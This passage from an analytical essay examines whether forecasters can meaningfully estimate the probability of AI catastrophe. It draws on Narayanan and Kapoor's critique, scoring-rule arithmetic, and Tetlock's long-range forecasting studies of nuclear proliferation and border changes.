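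Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic overestimate of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable". They compare two hypothetical forecasters who answer different sets of questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true figure is one in a million. For a 95% chance that F has the better score, each would have to answer on the order of 100 million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

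The numbers are so large because F's advantage is tiny compared with the effect of luck. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, only a fraction ε of the events fall below it, and on those F gains an amount proportional to ε on the logarithmic score. F's average lead over all questions is therefore proportional to ε², or one in ten thousand. Both forecasters' scores vary from question to question by thousands of times that amount, depending on what happens. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million. With the Brier score, F's lead is proportional to ε³, and the number needed grows as 1/ε⁶.

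This argument relies on F and G answering different questions. In a forecasting tournament, people answer the same questions, so nearly all the luck cancels out when their scores are compared. On 99 questions in 100, F and G would give identical forecasts and get identical scores, whatever happened. The figures in this table come from repeating Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation with the constants put back in, and then changing which questions F and G answer.

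| Questions that F and G answer | Number needed, logarithmic score | Number needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, with true probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| The same questions, with true probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

Giving forecasters F and G the same questions cuts the number of questions needed by a factor of about 20,000 for the logarithmic score. Asking only about rare events cuts it by another factor of 100, because the organizers no longer use 99% of their questions on events about which F and G agree. That leaves about a thousand questions, which is far more than the 199 in the Good Judgment Project's first two seasons but feasible for a large research project.

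The result for rare events also makes sense without a scoring rule. Among 1,080 events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five will happen. F expects about five and G expects about eleven. If G's forecasts were right, there would be only about a 4% chance that five or fewer happened.

Forecasts can also be tested without a perfect forecaster for comparison. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events. If she is right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if none does, she has probably been overestimating. The same 300 questions would usually be enough to tell A, who says 1%, from B, who says one in a million. If B is right about events of this sort, almost certainly none will happen, and A's estimates will look too high. If A is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, and B's figure will then no longer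 be credible.

Overestimates of tail risks can therefore be detected if many similar events resolve and those events are independent. Forecasts about whether each of 300 banks will fail this year are not 300 separate tests if one financial crisis could bring down fifty of them. Forecasts of human extinction are the hardest to test, because extinction can happen only once and no one would survive to score them. Even if a forecaster had a good record on hundreds of 1% events in banking and politics, a critic could still reply that AI is different. The essay's case therefore depends much more on this lack of resemblance than on the arithmetic about F and G.

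In 2022 Nassim Taleb, author of *The Black Swan*, and his colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme events. They wanted researchers to use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare and very large outcomes. The people who ran the tournaments replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) that assessing extreme events had never been the goal, and that the question writers had deliberately left out very unlikely events.

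Tetlock and colleagues then conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall "toward zero" as events become rarer. They also wrote that nobody had tested whether their ways of selecting and training forecasters produce teams that can cope with tail risks, and that neither side knows how rare an event has to be before the methods stop helping. Someone who cites the tournaments to support a 1% estimate of AI catastrophe is therefore relying on a skill that the tournaments' own organizers considered untested as of 2022.

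### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters tend to overestimate AI risk, so averaging their estimates may not cancel out the errors. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they can reasonably fear that the changes will be bad. Within the AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Forecasting also overlaps heavily with effective altruism, so worry about AI may draw some people into forecasting. Samotsvety's estimate was lower among its members from outside the movement, which fits this suspicion, but five people are too few to be conclusive.

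Forecasters have biases on other subjects too, but those can be checked against results. If election forecasters overestimated incumbents' chances, it would be clear after a few elections. Good forecasters also change their estimates when they get new evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor think there is very little evidence that could change anyone's estimate of AI extinction risk much in either direction. They suspect that people's estimates mostly reflect what they believed when they joined the community. Combining many forecasts wouldn't correct this bias if most of the forecasters lean the same way.

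They also blame the logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens can never recover her score, while one who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event loses almost nothing. They argue that a forecaster who is unsure of the risk therefore does best by choosing the higher end of her range.

This is the weakest item on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a risk is equally likely to be 10%, 1% or 0.1%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 3.7%, even though her median is 1%. The mean is also the right figure for anyone who has to act on her beliefs. If she faced 300 such risks, a hundred at each probability, she should expect about eleven of them, or 3.7%, to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean, and suggest that the median may be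 closer to what people mean by a true belief. Even if it is, the mean is not an exaggeration. The Brier score also has no infinite penalty. When an event happens, the penalty is 1 for a forecast of zero and 0.98 for a forecast of 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons people might underestimate the risk only in another footnote. They call these reasons less persuasive and set them aside because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. Aryeh Englander, commenting at AI Snake Oil, where the essay first appeared, asked whether the uncertainty applies in both directions. He is right about the evidence. If nobody can tell an inflated estimate from an accurate one, a list of possible upward biases is a reason to distrust high estimates, but it can't show that the true risk is low.

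### What the essay's authors accept

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a unique event can be given a probability. They recommend, and largely agree with, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which argues that percentages let a speaker express a hundred levels of confidence, while phrases like "somewhat likely" allow about four. They object specifically to using AI extinction estimates in public policy, because the evidence behind the current numbers is poor. Better evidence could change that, though they don't expect it to. Molly Hickman objected in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating a number helps people reason even about events with no clear reference class.

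Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of AI milestones. If someone has correctly predicted when AI would reach several milestones, there is some reason to trust her about later ones. But what a forecast shows depends on how the question defines the milestone. In mid-2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus jointly gave a 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they agreed, they would want the safe transition to such AI to be a global priority. They did agree with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In their view, this performance indicates little about whether AI could even replace workers. Defining a milestone narrowly can make it easier to check, but it also makes a correct forecast less relevant to catastrophe.

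### What a calibration record can prove

Other critics question how much good calibration shows, even on the questions where forecasters have achieved it. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht argues that it can show very little. He and Juan Carlos Perdomo wrote a survey of "defensive forecasting", a family of methods that choose each forecast to correct the errors in earlier ones.

In the simplest method, a forecaster predicts no rain on the first day, and every day after that she predicts whatever happened the day before. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, show that after 100 days the average of her predictions will be within one percentage point of the frequency of rain. Her predictions are the outcomes shifted by one day, so the two totals can differ only by the last day's weather. If wet and dry days alternate, her average will still be accurate even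 though she is wrong almost every day. More elaborate versions track errors at each probability level and choose the next forecast to offset them. They need no knowledge of the subject and achieve good calibration on any series of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who sees each forecast first.

In Theory of Computing Report's *Calibrated Games* (2026), Recht reminded readers impressed by a prediction market record that "cooking the books isn't the same as clairvoyance". The warning is fair for someone who cites only a calibration chart, but it weakens the tournament results less. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that methods for cooking the books in this way often just settle on the base rate, like a forecaster who says "20%" every morning.

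Recht extends his claim to the Brier score, but there the bookkeeper is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as someone who knew the overall frequency in advance and repeated it every time. If half the answers are yes, that person would score 0.5 on the Good Judgment Project's scale, where lower is better. Superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question. The bookkeeper also has to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, and superforecasters usually had to wait months. They must have known something about the events, but their knowledge of Greece or the South China Sea is of little use for forecasting AI, and on a question about 2100 they have no earlier errors to correct.

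In *The Bookmaker* (The Point, 2024), a review of the election forecaster Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*, Recht and Leif Weatherby also argue that people put numbers on the future because numbers make the unknown feel known, and so less frightening. They dispute Silver's suggestion that there is a scientific consensus about AI doom. Their explanation for why people use numbers fits anxious voters checking an election forecast better than it fits AI risk, where people often publish a number to alarm others.

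Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher who works on Bayesian methods, makes a sharper distinction than Narayanan and Kapoor do, accepting probabilities that come from data or simulations and rejecting those that only express a belief. His example in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* is Scott Alexander's predictions for 2019. Of the 37 predictions to which Alexander gave an 80% probability, 31 came true. Masrani thinks this result is evidence that Alexander's feeling of confidence is trustworthy, but not evidence about the future. Anyone could have learned the same thing by asking Alexander a few hundred pub quiz questions, without waiting a year.

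The pub quiz example illustrates well that calibration is largely self-knowledge, but Masrani overlooks resolution, the other skill that set superforecasters apart. Self-knowledge may also help with new subjects. A person who knows when she lacks expertise ought to be more careful about AI than someone who doesn't, though being careful won't help her determine whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

Masrani also complains that numbers displace arguments. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the expert community's rough view that AI has a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert and puts the chance at 0.00001%. He writes that neither of them would learn anything from the exchange, because anyone can make up a number and defend it this way. The parody is slightly unfair to Ord, who was reporting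 a community's view, which one dissenting expert wouldn't change much. But the criticism does apply to debates in which people exchange personal p(doom)s without giving their reasons.

Drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, Masrani also argues that nobody can forecast, even in probabilities, events that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. He puts superintelligent AI in this group, along with the mass starvation that Thomas Malthus predicted. The return of Halley's comet is different because it doesn't depend on what people learn in the meantime. Masrani borrows an example from Ord, the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which people once had to take seriously but which vanished once they knew more.

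New knowledge can invalidate a forecast about AI, since a breakthrough in alignment, or a proof that some approach is hopeless, could change the risk completely. But a general rule against forecasting anything that depends on future knowledge goes too far. The price of computing power also depends on inventions that nobody has made yet, and it has fallen steadily enough for people to extrapolate it for decades.

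Masrani does not conclude that people can ignore AI. He considers the risk worth time and resources because his original decision to do nothing didn't survive the criticism of Yudkowsky, Alexander and others. He and Ben Chugg, with whom he hosts a podcast, defended their view of probability at length against the interviewer Liron Shapira in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* takes the objection further, arguing that a probability is useful only if evidence can correct it. An epidemiologist who thought in early 2020 that COVID-19 killed 10% of the people it infected would soon have learned from hospital data that the true figure was nearer 1%. By contrast, no outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong, because it allows for AI going well or badly. AI researchers do run experiments that could prove them wrong, for instance on whether a model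 behaves deceptively under given conditions. But nobody has a method for turning those results into a probability of extinction, as epidemiologists could turn hospital admissions into expected deaths.

The missing link between experiments and extinction is a serious gap. The complaint that a 30% estimate can't be refuted applies to more than AI, because no single outcome can refute any forecast between 0 and 100%. Tournament forecasts avoid this problem only because there are many of them to check together. A single outcome can still favor one forecaster over another. If humanity survived the period in question, that outcome would have been ten times as likely under a p(doom) of 50% as under one of 95% (50% against 5%), although Cosmos Institute holds that no observation could settle a dispute between the two. Survival would do almost nothing to separate 1% from 0.01%, since it is nearly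 certain under both.

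## Tetlock on how far ahead forecasts can be trusted

Critics of long-range AI estimates can quote Tetlock. In *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, he reports "no evidence" that geopolitical or economic forecasters can see ten years ahead beyond "the excruciatingly obvious", such as that there will be conflicts. A few will get lucky if enough people make enough forecasts, but he doesn't count that as skill. He adds that in his first study, the basis for *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' accuracy had declined toward chance by five years out.

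Tetlock's "no evidence" was a fair description of the research in 2015, because hardly anyone had scored ten-year forecasts. But he also offered an explanation, which was that in a complex system a tiny disturbance can grow until it changes everything, as in the story of the butterfly whose wingbeat alters the weather weeks later. If that is why forecasters fail, better methods won't help them much. This explanation went beyond his data, and in 2023 he and his colleagues published results that fit it on some subjects but not others.

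In a Foreign Policy article excerpted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, Tetlock and his co-author wrote that most experts were only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps at forecasting five years ahead. They still advised organizations to put numbers on their long-term expectations and score them, though this might take decades.

### How far accuracy fell

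In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy went back to the data behind the five-year claim. The grantmaker's staff make forecasts about their grants, some for ten years or more ahead, and he wanted to know how much to rely on these. He found that accuracy had declined "toward" chance, but by less than he had first assumed. The forecasts that the 2005 book calls long-term mostly covered three to five years. When Tetlock wrote it, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

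A new experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, so Muehlhauser also looked for old forecasts whose dates had passed. There were plenty, but many were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 left it unclear whether a machine that could only play excellent chess would count. Another from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That sounds like the internet, but the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

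Even precisely worded forecasts could be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were, or used words such as "likely", so nobody could check their calibration. Muehlhauser rarely found a comparison group or a simple rule for the forecasters to beat, so he couldn't tell whether accurate forecasts came from skill or easy questions. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since, as far as he could tell, nobody who ran or funded even the best-known exercises had ever checked the answers.

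Muehlhauser complained that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal. Believers cite a few prescient predictions and doubters cite a few flops, but these examples don't show how often such forecasts succeed. He commissioned researchers who had already scored a large collection of predictions to do a new study of long-range forecasts, but he warned readers not to draw major conclusions from it. The researchers had treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which led to odd verdicts.

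Muehlhauser did find something encouraging about superforecasters in an unpublished report that the Good Judgment Project had sent to IARPA. The report charted accuracy at different times before a question closed, using a measure called AUC. AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than guessing. Superforecasters did substantially better, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with their accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods.

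There is reason to be even more cautious than this reading suggests. Most of the project's questions closed within six months, so the forecasts made 375 days ahead came from a small and possibly unusual set of questions. If those questions were easier, they could hide a real decline in accuracy. The chart also stops at about a year, and 2100 was more than 80 years away when Muehlhauser wrote.

The shape of any such curve depends on the questions as well as the forecasters. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can predict next week's lottery numbers. So it makes little sense to look for a single number of years after which forecasting stops working. Tetlock's next study compared two subjects over the same 25 years.

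### The 25-year forecasts

Tetlock's first project included a few questions with much later dates. The researchers asked these only when they had the opportunity, because few people in the 1980s and 1990s expected anyone to show skill over 25 years. By 2022 the 25-year questions could be scored, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They thanked Muehlhauser for prodding them and said they might never have written the paper otherwise.

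Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each country on a list of 21 was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers left out implausible candidates such as Iceland because including them would have made everyone look skilled. They counted four of the 1988 participants and 11 of the 1997 participants as experts on nuclear proliferation because it was a large part of their professional work. They counted nine of the 1997 participants as experts on borders.

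India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Nine of the 40 borders changed, including Russia's with Ukraine. The table compares the forecasters with a simple rule that gives every case the average frequency of change for that period. The rule has an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known those frequencies beforehand.

| Subject and horizon | Simple rule | Non-experts | Experts |
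|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

(Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale; lower is better.)

Averaged over the three periods, experts scored 0.034 on nuclear weapons and non-experts 0.057. Both groups were well calibrated, and the experts' lead came almost entirely from resolution, on which they did twice as well. Over 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts put a country's chances above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so their lead didn't come simply from predicting proliferation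 more often.

Experts and non-experts did about equally well on borders, averaging 0.097 and 0.092, a difference well within chance. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast with each added year as they did on nuclear weapons. By 25 years, both groups were only slightly more accurate than the simple rule.

### How much the study can bear

The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses, starting with its size. It had only four experts in one year and eleven in another. Only three countries went nuclear, and two of them did so in the same year, India first and Pakistan in response. The statistical tests treat each combination of country, year of asking and time horizon as a separate case, 126 in all. This makes the evidence look firmer than it is, because anyone who understood the rivalry between India and Pakistan in the 1990s got several of those cases right at once.

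The answer scale was also crude. Participants had to choose a multiple of 10%, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if a chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, but it means the study can't distinguish someone who thought a country had a 4% chance from someone who thought it had none. Much of the disagreement about AI is in that range, including the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and the superforecasters' 1%.

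Participants spent only about a minute on each country. The results might therefore be too pessimistic, since people with more time, training and teammates could have done better.

The choice of topics probably inflated the forecasters' accuracy more than anything else did. Tetlock and his colleagues wanted to give them "a sporting chance", so they picked topics that change slowly and have known causes. They concede that any predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Forecasts of stock markets or election winners over 25 years would almost certainly have been less accurate. AI does not change slowly, and the researchers expect accuracy to fall faster when the frequency of events is unstable.

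No superforecasters took part in the study, because its last participants answered more than a decade before Tetlock's team identified the first ones. Anyone who cites it as evidence that superforecasters can forecast 25 years ahead is relying on other people's accuracy. The most successful forecasters in the study were subject specialists, a group that superforecasters are known for outperforming.

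The researchers also extended their results to 50 and 100 years by fitting a curve to the forecasters' errors. On that projection, nuclear experts forecasting a century ahead would still beat someone who answers 50% to everything, while forecasts about borders would become as bad as that soon after 50 years. Neither result is much evidence about skill. Answering 50% always scores 0.25, and answering with the event's true average frequency can never do worse. For an event that happens 20% of the time, it scores 0.16. A forecaster could therefore beat the 50% answer at 100 years without knowing anything about particular countries. The curve also has two adjustable constants and was fitted to only three time horizons.

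Still, Tetlock and his colleagues write in the study that his 2005 book did not show "the futility of forecasting beyond 3 or 5 years", because it contained no data bearing directly on that question. This corrects a common reading of the book. It is also consistent with his 2015 remark that there was no evidence of skill at ten years, since there was almost no evidence of any kind. But anyone who quotes that remark as if Tetlock had tested ten-year forecasts and found that they failed is misreading it.

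### Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists

Tetlock and his colleagues describe two idealized camps in the wider dispute. Radical Skeptics hold that forecasting world politics far ahead is futile. They argue that events too small to measure can change the course of history, so apparent long-range skill is probably luck. Moderate Meliorists expect forecasters to succeed on some subjects and fail on others. They argue that some systems tend to return to a stable state after a shock, and that people who understand those systems can forecast further ahead. By this classification, the butterfly passage in *Superforecasting* is a Skeptic's argument, although Tetlock's own research program is plainly Meliorist.

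Skeptics and Meliorists can each explain away almost any result. A Skeptic can dismiss the nuclear forecasts as answers to easy questions, but the researchers reply that the experts kept their lead even when the comparison included only the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, or those three plus Iran. A Meliorist can blame the border results on rushed conditions, but the researchers find this explanation weak because the rush affected nuclear forecasters just as much.

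To prevent this sort of stalemate, they want both camps to bet on a study's results before anyone runs it. The bets would be on effect size, which here means experts' lead over non-experts divided by the typical spread of that lead from case to case. Beyond five years, Skeptics might expect an effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and Meliorists might expect 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The nuclear result was 0.4, four standard deviations from the Skeptics' guess but only about one and a third from the Meliorists'. The border result was close to zero, as Skeptics would predict. Because the choice of subject could largely determine which side wins, the researchers suggest letting each side nominate questions that it thinks will count against the other.

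Nobody has made such a bet about AI forecasts over 25 years. People who disagree about whether superforecasters can estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 can hold their positions for decades without saying what would change their minds.

### Causal regularity

Experts did much better on nuclear weapons than on borders. In a commentary on the study, the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the difference comes from "causal regularity", meaning how consistently the same causes produce the same result. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues discuss his commentary in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. A country needs particular materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists can list them. But borders change for many different reasons, and someone who understands secession in Canada may know little about the dispute between Congo and Rwanda.

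Treisman's idea also implies that specialists should have an advantage only when a process is moderately regular, because everyone can forecast a very regular process and nobody can forecast a very irregular one. He adds that distant forecasts can be easier than near ones, citing his own research on how economic development affects democracy. Growing richer may make a country more likely to become democratic eventually without giving much indication of whether it will happen next year.

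Tetlock and his colleagues found support for this when they scored the 25-year forecasts by AUC. Nuclear experts' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while non-experts' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, which is still much better than guessing. Treisman proposed his explanation after seeing these results, so they don't test it. The researchers suggest testing it with forecasts for 2024 to 2049, giving some non-experts a checklist of what a country needs to acquire nuclear weapons. If the theory is right, such a list should help much more with nuclear weapons than with borders.

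Etel Solingen, a specialist on nuclear proliferation, suspected that the non-experts had relied on a single theory, held by many scholars at the time, that states in a dangerous world would sooner or later want their own bomb if they could build one. The forecasts partly support her suspicion. Non-experts gave Japan and South Korea a 10% chance each over 25 years, twice the experts' figure, and gave Saudi Arabia 14% against the experts' 6%. They also gave lower chances than the experts did to the three countries that did go nuclear. The experts were wrong about Iran, though, giving it a 52% chance, slightly above the non-experts' 46%.

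The political scientist Poast thinks the difference is mostly technical. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, he argues that a well-informed newspaper reader will misjudge how hard it is to build a bomb but can follow a border dispute fairly well. He also questions whether yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to study, because a good theory usually predicts that one thing will happen if another does. In 1990 the scholar John Mearsheimer warned that Europe would return to major war, assuming that the NATO alliance would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, but many people later counted his warning as a failure.

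Poast concludes that Mearsheimer's forecast was "actually quite accurate", which gives him too much credit. The forecast remains untested because NATO survived, so nobody found out what would have happened without it. Many AI forecasts are likely to go untested for the same reason. If someone gives a 30% chance of catastrophe unless governments slow down AI development, and governments do slow it down, the absence of a catastrophe won't count for or against her forecast.

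Tetlock had made a similar point four years before Treisman. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* (2019), he said that people can predict some distant things "if there is a very strong science base for them". He mentioned climate change and, to some degree, population, though he noted that population forecasts vary surprisingly widely.

By this standard, the future price of computing power is a more promising subject than whether people will keep control of machines much more capable than themselves. Carlsmith's six premises are close to a checklist for the question of control. But the nuclear specialists could draw on decades of cases in which countries had built bombs, tried to build them or given up, while nobody has tried a checklist for AI takeover on cases where the answer is known.

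### Forecasts of nuclear war

The part of the 2023 study that most resembles AI forecasting has received less attention. In 1997 the researchers also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. This was an extreme event that had not happened since 1945, and the 100-year forecasts can't be fully scored until 2097.

| Horizon from 1997 | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
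|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

(Average probability of at least one use of a nuclear weapon in combat.)

No one used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the experts have the better score so far, 0.01 against 0.06, but only because they gave lower probabilities. If a war had broken out before 2007, they would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues conclude more generally that one unexpected disaster will discredit the best forecasters whenever they thought it less likely than other people did. They add that nobody will ever know whether the true risk over that period was 5% a year, in which case the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller.

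Even if the experts did understand nuclear war better, trusting their forecasts for 2047 and 2097 over the non-experts' would hardly change the estimate, because the two groups gave almost identical figures for those dates. The researchers think a Meliorist would be surprised if a good 25-year record were no guide to accuracy over the next 75 years, and a Skeptic would be surprised if it were much of one. The data can't settle that disagreement before 2047.

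Because of this problem, the researchers recommend the logarithmic score for forecasts of catastrophes. It heavily penalizes forecasters who give a low probability to a catastrophe that then happens, and the researchers want forecasters to share society's fear of missing one. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the same penalty for inflated estimates. Neither scoring rule can make up for the limited evidence that a single run of history provides.

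Researchers can run a more modest test right away by checking whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other. Tetlock suggested this for very rare events in 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. He said that waiting for an event that happens once in hundreds of thousands of years "requires a lot of patience from the research sponsors". But if someone thinks she is more likely to die in a car crash than to die of any cause, researchers can tell without waiting that she has made a mistake.

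The same kind of check works for forecasts over different lengths of time. If an event has probability *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A steady risk of 1% a year therefore becomes about 63% over a century. Adding the yearly risks would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%. The 1997 experts' estimate of 5% for ten years implies about 40% over a hundred, which matches the estimate they gave. The non-experts' 13% implies about 75%, far above their estimate of 42%. Some of that large gap could come from averaging the answers of people who disagreed widely, or from a belief that the danger would fade.

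Across the study's main questions, participants' forecasts fit the compounding formula somewhat better than simple addition. The researchers also report that nuclear experts were more consistent than others, and they treat this as part of the experts' skill. However, their statistical test found no reliable difference in consistency between experts and non-experts.

The check can be useful for AI forecasts. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance in the next decade and a 10% chance by 2100 must believe that nearly all the danger comes in the first ten years. That might be reasonable if she expects the arrival of superintelligence either to cause a catastrophe or to end the danger, but she should be able to explain it. The check can't show whether 10% was right, because someone who consistently overstates the risk by a factor of a hundred will pass it.

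### What Tetlock's caveats mean for AI estimates

Tetlock has openly acknowledged that superforecasting has had little long-range testing. At EA Global in 2019 he said the longest forecasts in his work on political judgment were for five to ten years, apparently leaving aside the 25-year questions that had not yet come due. The longest in the IARPA tournaments were for 18 to 24 months. The interviewer asked whether to put questions such as the chance of a nuclear exchange under a particular president to a team of superforecasters and act on their answers. Tetlock replied that he wasn't sure superforecasting was "ready for prime-time applications" in its current form. He thought it could be in principle, with a dedicated and ideologically diverse group.

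Tetlock discussed AI in the same conversation, but mostly by looking at nearer events that could be early signs of larger changes. Subject experts had told his team which early signs they would expect if AI were going to displace large numbers of white-collar workers by 2040 or 2050. One was a computer beating the world champion at the board game Go, which happened in 2016. Tetlock said this raised the probability of the larger scenario "a little bit", and warned that the method depended on the experts being right about which signs mattered.

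In their 2022 reply to Taleb, Tetlock and colleagues likened dismissing superforecasting to dismissing scientists who had improved people's eyesight by 30% because nobody could yet see predators miles away. This is a good defense of the forecasting tournaments, but in making it they also concede the critics' main point. If AI catastrophe is like the distant predators, better short-range forecasts don't show that anyone can foresee it.

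Tetlock has nevertheless continued to study such forecasts. He co-wrote *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results of the XPT. The specialists in that tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Tetlock's involvement shows that he thinks these estimates are worth collecting and comparing, but not that he endorses any of them.

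Given Tetlock's caveats, neither the Good Judgment Project nor the 25-year study is evidence that people can accurately estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Anyone who gives an estimate, whether 20% or 0.1%, has to defend it with arguments about AI.

Tetlock's work doesn't show that long-range AI risk estimates are worthless, or that nobody could ever make good ones. Proliferation experts managed to forecast at least one subject in world politics over 25 years, under poor conditions, though the sample was small and the questions were favorable. Before 2023, a critic could reasonably have suspected that nobody could forecast anything interesting in world politics that far ahead. A critic who wants to rule out distant AI forecasts now needs a reason specific to AI, such as its lack of past cases, and can't rely on the distance alone.

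The study also makes it harder to decide whether to believe AI experts or superforecasters. Its best long-range forecasters were specialists, so extending the nuclear result to AI would mean giving more weight to the AI experts, who are more worried than the superforecasters. Extending the border result would give no reason to prefer either group. Treisman's idea suggests that the choice depends on whether AI specialists know of dependable causes that well-informed outsiders miss, which a forecaster's record in geopolitics can't show.

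## The case for stating probabilities anyway

Someone can accept that nobody has shown skill at forecasting AI catastrophe and still think people should say how likely they believe it is. "I give it 10%" reports a belief, and listeners can find the report useful without sharing the belief. Most of the good arguments for explicit probabilities defend only reporting beliefs this way, so they don't depend on the results of Tetlock's forecasting tournaments.

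Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, made several arguments for stating probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, her August 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Earlier that year on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander had defended giving probabilities for unique events. Both sometimes also treat the numbers as trustworthy, which requires a different kind of evidence.

### Acting without a number

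Scoblic and Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), an article on national security planning, opens with "Every policy is a prediction." A government that imposes sanctions expects them to work, whether or not anyone writes down how likely that is. Similarly, a person who ignores the danger from AI acts as if it were small.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, made a similar argument in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that people in congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is big enough to discuss but hardly ever state the figure they are starting from.

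The argument is sound, but people's choices imply only rough limits on what they believe. Suppose a $1,000 precaution would certainly prevent a loss of $1 million. Someone who cares only about average costs should buy it if she thinks the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. If she refuses, she is acting as if the chance were lower, but her refusal doesn't show whether she thinks it is 0.09% or one in a billion. She may also have refused because she doubts the precaution would work. To learn more about what she believes, someone has to ask her for a number.

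Rough probabilities may be useful even to critics of explicit numbers who prefer plans that work whatever happens. The blogger titotal, who wrote a long critique of the timelines behind *AI 2027*, advised people to look for plans "robust to extreme uncertainty". Eli Lifland, replying as elifland, mostly agreed, but said such advice is hard to follow without "at least a vague idea" of how likely the various possibilities are, and noted that titotal gave no probability for AGI by 2030. Hickman makes the same complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor, asking what range they mean when they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" of AI risk.

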